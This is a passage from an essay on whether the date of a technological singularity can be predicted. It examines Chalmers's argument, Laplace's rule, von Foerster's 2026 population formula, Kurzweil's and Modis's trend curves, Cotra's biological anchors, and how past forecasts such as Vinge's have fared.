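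Nick Bostrom later made the claim more modest. According to Fisher and Severini, he said that what he called posthumanity depended on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both likely, but did not think anyone could guarantee either in advance. Fisher and Severini call people who treat the transformation as certain strong transformationalists, and people like Bostrom, who treat it as probable, weak ones. Some sceptics dispute particular forecasts, while others, such as the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. That limit makes sense for an economist who relies on what existing systems can do, but it means his estimate doesn't cover later effects.

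### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky's reply to McCarthy's kind of argument starts with a chess example. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, then the best-known chess champion alive, plays brilliantly. The belief does not help him predict Kasparov's next move. He can only guess the best move he can find himself, and he would guess the same for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. But the belief does help him predict who will win. Yudkowsky thought it remarkable that he could foresee the outcome "without being able to predict any of the intermediate steps".

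A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion thread on the essay, found it less remarkable that we can predict an outcome without knowing the route. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but anybody can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. Another reader, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* itself, pointed out a difference. If we know the chance of a pinball bouncing left or right at every pin, we can prove that it will reach the bottom. Knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves would not tell us the result, the commenter argued, because we also need to know that he is trying to win.

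Either way, the principle holds for Kasparov as it did for Deep Blue, but it helps much less with human-level AI. AI researchers are trying to win, as Kasparov was, but the confidence in Kasparov also rests on his record. Chess players have ratings, calculated from past results, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here *d* is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. For Kasparov at his peak rating of 2851 against a grandmaster rated 2500, *d* is 351 and the expected score is about 0.88, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. Nobody can do this calculation for AI research, because the problem researchers are trying to solve has no rating. They have never built human-level AI, so they also have no past results to estimate one from.

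A tournament chess game ends within hours, so a spectator who predicts that Kasparov will win does not have to work out when, whereas research can go on for centuries. A novelist who has not yet thought of an ending may reasonably promise the book by Christmas, but only if she has written other books and knows how long they took.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares similarly divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water is an easy call, while predicting where each of its molecules will end up is a hard one. They think it fairly easy to predict that people will eventually build something they badly want if the laws of physics allow it, and they mention aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and Moon rockets. Predicting when people will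 build it is a hard call. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the most vocal in arguing that superintelligence is coming, but they agree with McCarthy about the date.

I would also give the easy prediction slightly less credit, since aeroplanes and Moon rockets are on the list because they worked. Physics also allows cities on the Moon and tunnels under the Atlantic, and some people have long wanted both. A prediction that they will be built eventually can never be proved wrong, because it has no deadline.

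### What an existence proof proves

The usual reason for thinking that human-level AI is physically possible is that brains exist. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), built this into the most careful statement of the case for eventual arrival. He writes AI for intelligence of at least human level, AI+ for intelligence greater than any human's, and AI++ for intelligence as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, each with the proviso "absent defeaters":

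1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people will probably be able to copy its workings in a computer one day. And evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding or foresight, so engineers, who have some of both, should be able to produce it too. Both reasons depend on the existence proof. The philosopher John Searle rejects it because he thinks the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent. But his objection is about whether a machine really understands anything, and a forecaster who defines human-level AI by the work it does can leave that question open.

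The second premise needs what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can improve to get more intelligence. Human reproduction makes human-level minds but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. So brain copying, the most concrete route to the first premise, gives little support to the second. A copied brain could run faster and do research on other methods, which may be enough, but then we need to know what those methods are. The route therefore matters even though the argument was designed to work without specifying one.

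The third premise depends on repeating the step from AI to AI+ as many times as necessary, which assumes that greater intelligence brings proportionately greater skill at designing intelligence. Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth apply here, and he argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes them.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades or years. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, concluded that AI++ might be likely but would not come within the lifetime of anyone now alive. That doesn't follow, because "within centuries" sets a latest date and doesn't rule out an earlier one. Chalmers's estimate of the time between stages is narrower than his estimate of the time to the first stage.

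A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further intelligent systems, such as a natural disaster, a lack of motivation, or a decision to prevent it. The argument is right to allow for defeaters, because people might well choose to stop, but allowing for them also makes the argument hard to test. If no human-level AI exists in 2500, a defender can look for a defeater and will surely find a few candidates in the preceding five centuries.

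Other existence proofs have been poor guides to dates. Birds had always shown that heavy things can fly, but nobody flew a powered aeroplane until 1903. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release large amounts of energy, and engineers know a great deal about how it does so, but they have been working on fusion power stations since the 1950s without completing one. An existence proof is a strong reason to believe that something is possible and a fairly good reason to expect that people will eventually build it.

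### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good grounds, because physicists were splitting nuclei by firing charged particles at them, most of the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

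Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and was annoyed. By his own account, he was crossing a street in Bloomsbury soon afterwards when he saw a way round the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would cause two more, and the process would sustain itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934.

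Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction, and his early candidates were wrong. The answer came in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium splits when neutrons strike it, which almost no one had expected. Szilard was in Chicago in December 1942 when Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reactor, a little over nine years after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine."

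This is the strongest example for those who say an unknown route may be short. The leading expert knew of no route, but someone had the key idea within weeks, and a second unexpected discovery completed it. Anyone who had used McCarthy's argument in 1933 to conclude that atomic power must be far away would have been badly wrong, though McCarthy himself did not draw that conclusion.

But Szilard's case is famous because the wait was short, at nine years. Fermat's last theorem, a claim about whole numbers that Pierre de Fermat wrote in a margin in about 1637, was not proved until 1994. For most of those more than three and a half centuries, mathematicians had no idea which branch of mathematics would lead to a proof. At the start of either search, nobody could have known whether it would be short or long.

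In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which a scientist learns to induce radioactivity, and so to tap the energy of atoms, in 1933. Szilard read it not long before he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie produced artificial radioactivity in early 1934, a few months after Wells's date. Wells had read some good physics, but nothing in it gave him that year, so his near miss is little reason to trust another novelist's prediction.

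### Where a probability could come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask whether governments should act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only from past cases, from theory, or from judgement alone. The same test applies to predicted dates for the singularity, though the results differ somewhat.

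Past cases work well for car insurance. An insurer counts the accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class, and gets a figure that changes by perhaps a fifth if it chooses a slightly different group. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. The arrival of human-level AI has a slightly better one, since it is an invention and there have been many inventions, but past cases still narrow the answer very little, as the choice between Szilard and Fermat shows.

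The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of success from the number of failed attempts alone. If each year is an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance was equally likely at the start, then after *T* years of failure the probability that the next *N* years will all fail too is (*T* + 1)/(*T* + *N* + 1).

The field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so *T* was 51 when McCarthy gave his answers in 2007. The next 38 years run to 2045, and the chance of human-level AI by then comes out at 1 − 52/90, or about 42%. This forecast doesn't use a known route, so McCarthy's conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can give any probability.

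However, if we start counting in 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on what Charles Babbage's proposed computing machine might do, the answer falls to about 19%. The assumption that every year has the same chance is also plainly false, because AI had a handful of researchers in 1956 and many thousands later. The formula is quite a fair way to estimate a probability when we know little, but the result depends on choices that the evidence does not settle.

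The second ground for a prediction is theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, although none has struck in recorded history, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor's other example is Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a burglar on a certain night at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. A theory of this sort would be a route, or most of one. For AI, the nearest thing is the assumption that a machine will match people once it performs about as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the asteroid model, and McCarthy would have rejected it, since he thought computers were already fast enough by about 1977 and lacked only the right programs.

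The remaining method is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. Estimates near the top of the expert group were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the forecaster group.

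Some philosophers see nothing wrong with such numbers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains the standard view, on which a subjective probability measures how strongly a person believes something given the evidence, and only has to be consistent with that person's other probabilities. This requirement is very easy to meet, since one person could give superintelligence a 99% chance by 2030 and another could give it 1%, and both could be consistent. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, Andrew Lohn (2026) grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence on catastrophic risk, but adds that analysts have other tools for handling uncertainty and need not ask for probabilities at all.

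One of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections does not apply to forecasts of when the singularity will arrive. The objection is that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks. In their example, a forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports less than 1% would look as good as a perfect one until somebody had scored about a hundred million forecasts. A claim such as "40% by 2045" does not involve a tiny risk, and people will be around to check it. In the meantime, they can check the same forecaster on smaller questions about AI, but success on those shows skill at predicting progress along known routes. It does not show how well the forecaster can predict an event with no known route, just as Kasparov's chess record would not have shown how well he would play a game whose rules nobody had written.

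### "Soon" and "never"

People who predict that AI will fail often lack a route too, because they can't explain why every possible route must be blocked. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, compared AI to alchemy in 1965 and mocked the standard of computer chess. Two years later he lost to a chess program called Mac Hack. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines his criticism alongside another prediction made without a known route, the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, in which McCarthy and three colleagues expected significant progress from a single summer's work.

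Physicists can reasonably say "never" to perpetual motion machines without looking at the drawings, because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every design. Nobody has a law like that against human-level AI, and the existence of brains makes one unlikely. "Nobody knows how to do it" is a much weaker reason for saying "never", and Rutherford was wrong when he relied on it. It doesn't justify "not for centuries" either, since that would require knowing that the missing ideas are far away.

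A confident prediction that the singularity will come soon requires knowing that the missing ideas are close. Good had no such knowledge in 1965, when he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not by 2000. If nobody knows what the missing ideas are, nobody knows how many there are or how soon someone will find them. The sensible response is to spread the probability widely, with a real chance of early arrival and a real chance of a very long wait. On its own terms, McCarthy's argument therefore rules out both 95% confidence that the singularity will arrive by 2035 and 95% confidence that it won't arrive this century, but it allows figures in between.

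A narrower range needs either a route or something measurable that can stand in for one, and most people who offer a date have relied on a trend. Popper was suspicious of that too, because a trend, unlike an immutable law, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* has a section on this distinction.

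## Can a trend supply the date instead?

A forecaster can get a date from a trend by fitting a curve to past measurements, extending it and noting when it crosses a chosen level. Suppose a town of 10,000 people grows by 2% a year and its reservoir can supply 20,000. A planner can predict that the town will run short of water in about 35 years without knowing who will move there or why. The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the route, but the forecast holds only if growth stays at 2% and the reservoir can supply 20,000. People who date the singularity this way have to assume that a trend will last and that they know which level matters, and the second assumption is usually the weaker one.

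### Curves that reach infinity

Some forecasters do not have to choose a level, because their formula reaches infinity at a date the formula itself determines. Whether a formula does this depends on the kind of growth it describes.

In exponential growth the increase is proportional to the size, as with a bank account that pays a fixed rate of interest:

dx/dt = k·x, which gives x = x₀·exp(kt)

Here x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting size, t is the time and k is the growth rate. At 2% a year, x doubles about every 35 years. It is 2.7 times its starting size after 50 years and about 485 million times after 1,000 years, but it never becomes infinite.

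In hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises with size as well:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e), where e is greater than zero

We can solve this in three steps:

1. Put everything involving x on one side: x^(−(1+e)) dx = k dt.
2. Add up both sides from the start to time t: x₀^(−e) − x^(−e) = e·k·t.
3. Rearrange: x = (x₀^(−e) − e·k·t)^(−1/e).

The bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at T = 1/(e·k·x₀^e), when x becomes infinite. If x starts at 1, k is 0.02 and e is 1, then T is 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit within the 50 years.

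If e is only 0.1, T is 500 years. After the first 50 years, this curve reaches 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. Historical data are rarely good enough to distinguish the two, so a forecaster could fit either curve to the same 50 years of records, but only the first would give a date for infinity.

### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a hyperbolic curve for world population in the journal *Science*. They began with fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for food, so that their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills up. People can talk to one another and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at feeding itself and avoiding danger, and its growth rate might rise with its size. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world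 population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula, where N is the number of people and t is the year:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power of 0.99 corresponds to an e of about 1.01. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. Their fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke, but they meant the decade seriously. They calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict "doomsday" to within 30 years, and thought they could predict it to within about ten.

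| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the real population was ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date. The formula overtook the real figure around then. For the day before doomsday it gives about 62 trillion people, but the actual population was a little over eight billion.

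The forecast growth rate was wrong much earlier. In 1980 the formula required the population to grow by 2.1% a year, but it was growing by about 1.8%. For another fifteen years, anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the forecast was doing well.

This was because the mechanism had changed. Origo's Hungarian news article *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that better medicine, hygiene and food supply had sped up population growth because more children survived. Families then had fewer children, helped by contraception and the move to cities. More people still produced more ideas and more food, but the extra food no longer led to a larger population. Origo reports that the United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

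Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for cutting the world's birth rate to about half its 1960 level to keep the population steady. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. Von Foerster's group had imagined taxes on large families, but most parents decided for themselves to have fewer children.

Hyperbolic growth has since come back as a hypothesis about software. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from a model in which x is the quality of AI software and better software does more of the research. With e at 0.39, taken from other researchers' estimates, and an initial growth rate that would double software quality every 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity in 16.65 months. They stress that this is an illustration, not a forecast. The researchers who developed the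 original model read the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Li and colleagues also found that any fixed delay in putting each improvement to use, however short, prevents the infinity, although growth still becomes extremely fast. Software has no obvious counterpart to parents who want smaller families, but even a slight change in the mechanism can remove the date.

### The limit of thought in 1921

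In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Henry Adams (1909) got his date by dividing the history of human thought into religious, mechanical, electric and "ethereal" phases. He borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity and supposed that the length of each phase, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one.

Adams dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years. The electric phase would last for the square root of 300, about 17 years, and end in 1917. The ethereal phase would last about four more years and "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted another century, the limit would come in about 2025, but Adams thought the difference negligible.

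Adams's date depends on the unit of time, because the square root of a period changes with the unit. Three hundred years is also 30 decades, whose square root is about 5.5 decades, so the electric phase would have ended in 1955. In months, it would have ended in 1905. Adams got 1917 because he happened to count in years. He was modest about the exercise, and wrote that an "ignorant student" could only guess at what a trained physicist would do with it. He never explained how anyone would recognise the limit of thought, so even now it is hard to say that his date of 2025 was wrong.

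### How Kurzweil gets 2045

Ray Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, says that the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". The law in the title works like this:

1. People use each generation of technology to make the next, so progress speeds up.
2. Any one technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits. Its progress follows an S-curve.
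3. When one technology levels off, engineers move to another, which starts an S-curve of its own. Joined together, the S-curves make an exponential.
4. As the technology becomes more useful, people spend more on it, so the exponential itself gets steeper. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

Fisher and Severini quote Kurzweil's phrase for this, "a cascade of S-curves", and note that each curve is steeper than the last. His evidence was the computing speed that a thousand dollars bought in 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. These machines used five technologies in turn, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional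 chips to take over.

Because the curve never reaches infinity, he needs a level. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he chose it:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people.
2. In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The world will be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, so the new hardware made each year will match all human brains.
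3. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶, and each year's hardware will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.
4. The early 2030s will not bring a profound enough change to count as the singularity, but a billion times will.

In an interview on the website for his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gives the same date and the same factor of a billion. AI Impacts asks why the factor is a billion. If machines that match all human brains would not transform life, the calculation does not show that machines a billion times as powerful would. If they would, the date should be in the early 2030s. A much smaller problem is that the calculation compares the hardware made in one year with all the brains in existence.

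Kurzweil argues that large errors in his estimates barely move the date, which is true on the curve he projects. On that curve, the computation a thousand dollars buys grows a billionfold in about thirteen years, so being wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by only about four years. But that growth requires doubling every five months, far faster than anything in his data. In 2022 the research group Epoch AI found that the computation a dollar buys in graphics chips had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, a billionfold increase, or thirty doublings, would take about 75 years.

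### Every curve bends

Kurzweil's charts of great events from the Big Bang to the internet used data from two articles by Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts for businesses. In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), Modis complains that Kurzweil claimed to have fifteen independent sources, when one was the average of thirteen others and another was Modis's own guesses. Kurzweil also judged his curves by their correlation with the data. Modis points out that a nearly vertical line and a nearly horizontal one can be perfectly correlated, so a high correlation doesn't show that a curve fits.

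His main objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much room is left, which gives the logistic curve:

X = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculates that the two differ by 15% when X has reached 13% of its ceiling. By the time anyone can clearly see the curve bending, X can grow only about sevenfold more. Modis found that growth in American oil production, transistors and world population began to look explosive between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. Kurzweil had written that we were at about that stage, so Modis concluded that the ceiling was near and that the singularity could not happen.

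This would be a strong argument if all of technology followed one S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off but says that another takes over. Modis replies that the whole cascade lies inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Modis must be right eventually, since the universe contains only so much matter and energy, and Kurzweil accepts that. They disagree about when, and fitting a logistic S-curve to early data is a poor way to find out. Modis's fit to twentieth-century world population gave a ceiling of about nine billion, but his fit to two thousand years of population data gave 1.75 trillion, in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%.

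His forecast for the internet went worse. In the same chapter he wrote that the internet rush was over for the time being, and that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of people. He expected use in the European Union not to go much above 67%, and use in the rest of the world to rise from 18% to 33% in ten years. More than 90% of Americans and Europeans now use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about six billion people were online in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world's population. Modis did expect a new S-curve to start after a decade or so of slow growth. But if a new curve can always start, he has conceded most of what Kurzweil needs for his argument.

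Modis has done better at predicting great events, at least by his own count. In a later update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and finds none. His own curve puts the next in about 2033, perhaps a group of advances in AI, robotics and biology. This is a proper test, but Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. Someone else might choose the neural networks that learned to recognise images in 2012, or ChatGPT in 2022.

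### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a different objection in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They doubted that the hardware trend would last, but their main point was that a computer as fast as a brain would still need software to make it intelligent. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, that software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these approaches was likely to succeed by 2045.

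Understanding the brain was the least promising because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variety they find, so each discovery makes the remaining task look bigger. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their example of a programmer who wants to simulate a bird in flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because the programmer also needs to know how the parts work together.

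Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the design of the brain has to fit into the human genome, which holds about 800 million bytes, or around 50 million after compression. The brain looks far more complicated than that, he said, because growth repeats the same patterns millions of times. He also denied that software improves slowly. He noted that computers became about 43 million times faster at one standard planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

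The genome is a good answer to the claim that the brain is too complicated for anyone ever to understand, since 50 million bytes is not a vast amount of information, but it is little help in estimating how long understanding will take. Biologists have had the whole genome for over twenty years and still can't work out from it how the brain works. Kurzweil's book had argued that biologists would keep up with the hardware because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling every year, but a bigger database need not mean a better theory.

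Neuroscientists still have no detailed account of how the brain thinks, which is roughly what Allen and Greaves expected. But engineers built the language models that now do mathematical research without one, designing them from scratch and training them mostly on text. The bird example counts against Allen and Greaves here, since people who wanted to fly did not need to simulate a bird. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil mentioned neural networks that would learn by reading and expected them by the 2010s, which was a good guess. But he called copying the brain's design the "most compelling scenario", and most of his case about software rested on it.

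### What a trend can predict

Researchers have tested extrapolation and found that it works for some things. A more general form of Moore's law is that the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year. An older rule comes from Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who noticed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings reduce it to about 11% of the original.

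Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues compared these rules and four others in 2013, using records of cost and production for 62 technologies. They used the data up to a given past year to predict later costs, then checked the predictions against the actual costs. Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most of the technologies also grew exponentially, so it doubled at regular intervals.

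Farmer and François Lafond then worked out in 2016 how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the cost of each of 53 technologies as falling at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year that is never undone. If the shocks have a typical size of K and the forecaster has m years of past data, the typical error τ years ahead, measured on the logarithm of the cost, is about

K·√(τ + τ²/m)

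With yearly shocks of 10% and twenty years of data, the typical error is a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and about 3 forty years ahead. The errors are larger in the full model, because shocks in neighbouring years resemble each other. A factor of 3 is a wide margin, but the forecast is still useful for a technology that gets fifty times cheaper over those forty years.

These tests are also evidence against part of McCarthy's argument. In 1975, many of the ideas needed to make the chips of 1995 did not yet exist, but someone could still have predicted roughly what those chips would cost by extending the trend in costs. As Popper said, we can't know tomorrow's inventions today, but many small inventions can add up to a steady trend, much as many coin tosses add up to about half heads.

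However, every technology in these studies already existed and had a price. Farmer and Lafond also kept only technologies whose costs had clearly been falling. Nobody could include the cost of electricity from fusion power stations, because nobody has sold any. We can use a price trend for computing to predict fairly well what a calculation will cost in 2040, but not how many calculations it takes to do what a mind does, and Kurzweil's date depends on that number.

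### Biological anchors

The most careful attempt to fill this gap is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated in September 2020. She asked when someone would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used biology to estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020.

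Her lowest estimate, or anchor, is the computation one person's brain does while growing up. At perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about thirty years, that is 10²⁴ operations. Her highest is all the computation our ancestors' nervous systems did over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Four others fall in between, one based on the amount of information in the genome and three on how large neural networks learn. Cotra did not claim to know which anchor was right, so she gave each a weight, and the three neural-network anchors got about two-thirds of the total.

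She then added three trends. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed. The price of an operation would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach about a billion dollars by 2025 and keep doubling until it took up a noticeable share of the economy. If the first two trends both halve every two and a half years, each halves twelve times in thirty years, and together they make training about 17 million times cheaper. The result was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and roughly an 80% chance by 2100.

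That is a forecast, though people could argue about whether the event has happened. Its assumptions are far more explicit than Kurzweil's, and the one that matters most is the choice of anchor. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which would take about seventy years to make up at the rate of the first two trends. No plausible change to the hardware trend moves the date by as much. Cotra chose the weights on the anchors by judgement.

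Yudkowsky criticized the method in a December 2021 essay that called it a trick that never works. In an earlier comparison of this kind, in 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains and expected a supercomputer to match a human by 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection was that the brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the amount one needs is hardly evidence about the other. The number of operations depends on the algorithm, and nobody yet had the algorithm. He was applying McCarthy's point about the missing idea to estimates of computation. He also observed that anchors this far apart could support almost any date, and that the chosen weights had put human-level AI about thirty years away, as people often have, though he expected it sooner.

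Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, replied that he used the report mostly to set bounds. Engineers should be able to do what evolution did blindly, as Chalmers argued, so if they can one day afford as much computation as evolution used, they will very probably succeed, and they will probably need far less. This is a sensible use of the anchors, and Yudkowsky's objection barely affects it. But a bound only gives a date by which the event is likely to have happened, so it can't justify 2050 as the middle of the range.

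The trends have since been partly tested. Cotra was about right on spending, as the largest training runs cost something like a billion dollars by 2025, but she was much too cautious about algorithms. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, that rate reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 33,000, while the halving every two and a half years that Cotra assumed reduces it by a factor of only 16. This supports Yudkowsky, who had said that algorithms would matter more than the anchors allowed and that her date was too late.

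The training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, also tested the lowest anchor. Epoch AI estimated that the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times what Cotra had allowed for a human childhood. GPT-4 did not have an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, so Cotra was right to give the lowest anchor little weight. Anyone who had relied on that anchor alone would have predicted too early a date.

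In August 2022 Cotra moved her even-chance date ten years earlier, to about 2040. One reason was that she now thought AI would only need to do most of the work of AI research, because it could then develop whatever was still missing. People can check whether machines are doing that work without first deciding how much computation is equivalent to a brain.

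## How have the dated predictions turned out?

Von Foerster's formula gave 13 November 2026 as the date when world population would become infinite, but this did not happen. Most predictions of the singularity are harder to check because they concern a vaguer event or a date still to come.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge made two dated predictions in his 1993 essay. In the abstract he wrote that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, which was not superhuman in general. It is fair to count this prediction as a miss, though possibly a narrow one. Since Vinge wrote only of the means, a defender could say that the necessary chips and methods existed in 2023 and nobody had yet put enough of them together,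 but one could say that of almost any year.

Vinge was more careful in the body of the essay. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge named dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and as of December 2026 the window has four years left. Musk would say it has already arrived, but most people who follow the subject closely still put it in the future. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), gives a little under even odds that an AI able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027. Vinge's prediction may well turn out to be right.

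Vinge never said how surprised he would be, though. If he meant a 10% chance on each side, he gave an 80% chance to a 25-year period, and an arrival in 2029 would make that a very good forecast. An arrival in 2031 would be hard to score. Good's forecast for the twentieth century has the same weakness. It failed, but "more probable than not" could mean 51%, and someone who says 51% should expect to be wrong almost half the time.

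Vinge also listed signs of whether a singularity was coming. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused real mass unemployment, which has not happened yet. He gave a levelling-off in hardware performance in the early 2000s as a sign that there would be no singularity. Processor clock speeds did stall at about that time, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total performance kept rising.

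### Always twenty years away

One person's prediction is a small sample, so researchers have tried collecting many. The largest early attempt is by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 included a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year:

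- If the predictor gave a range, he took the middle of it.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source was a group of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- If the predictor dated something a little below or above human level, and nothing else, he used that date unchanged.

Some cases needed judgement. "Within thirty years", for instance, could be a range or a deadline.

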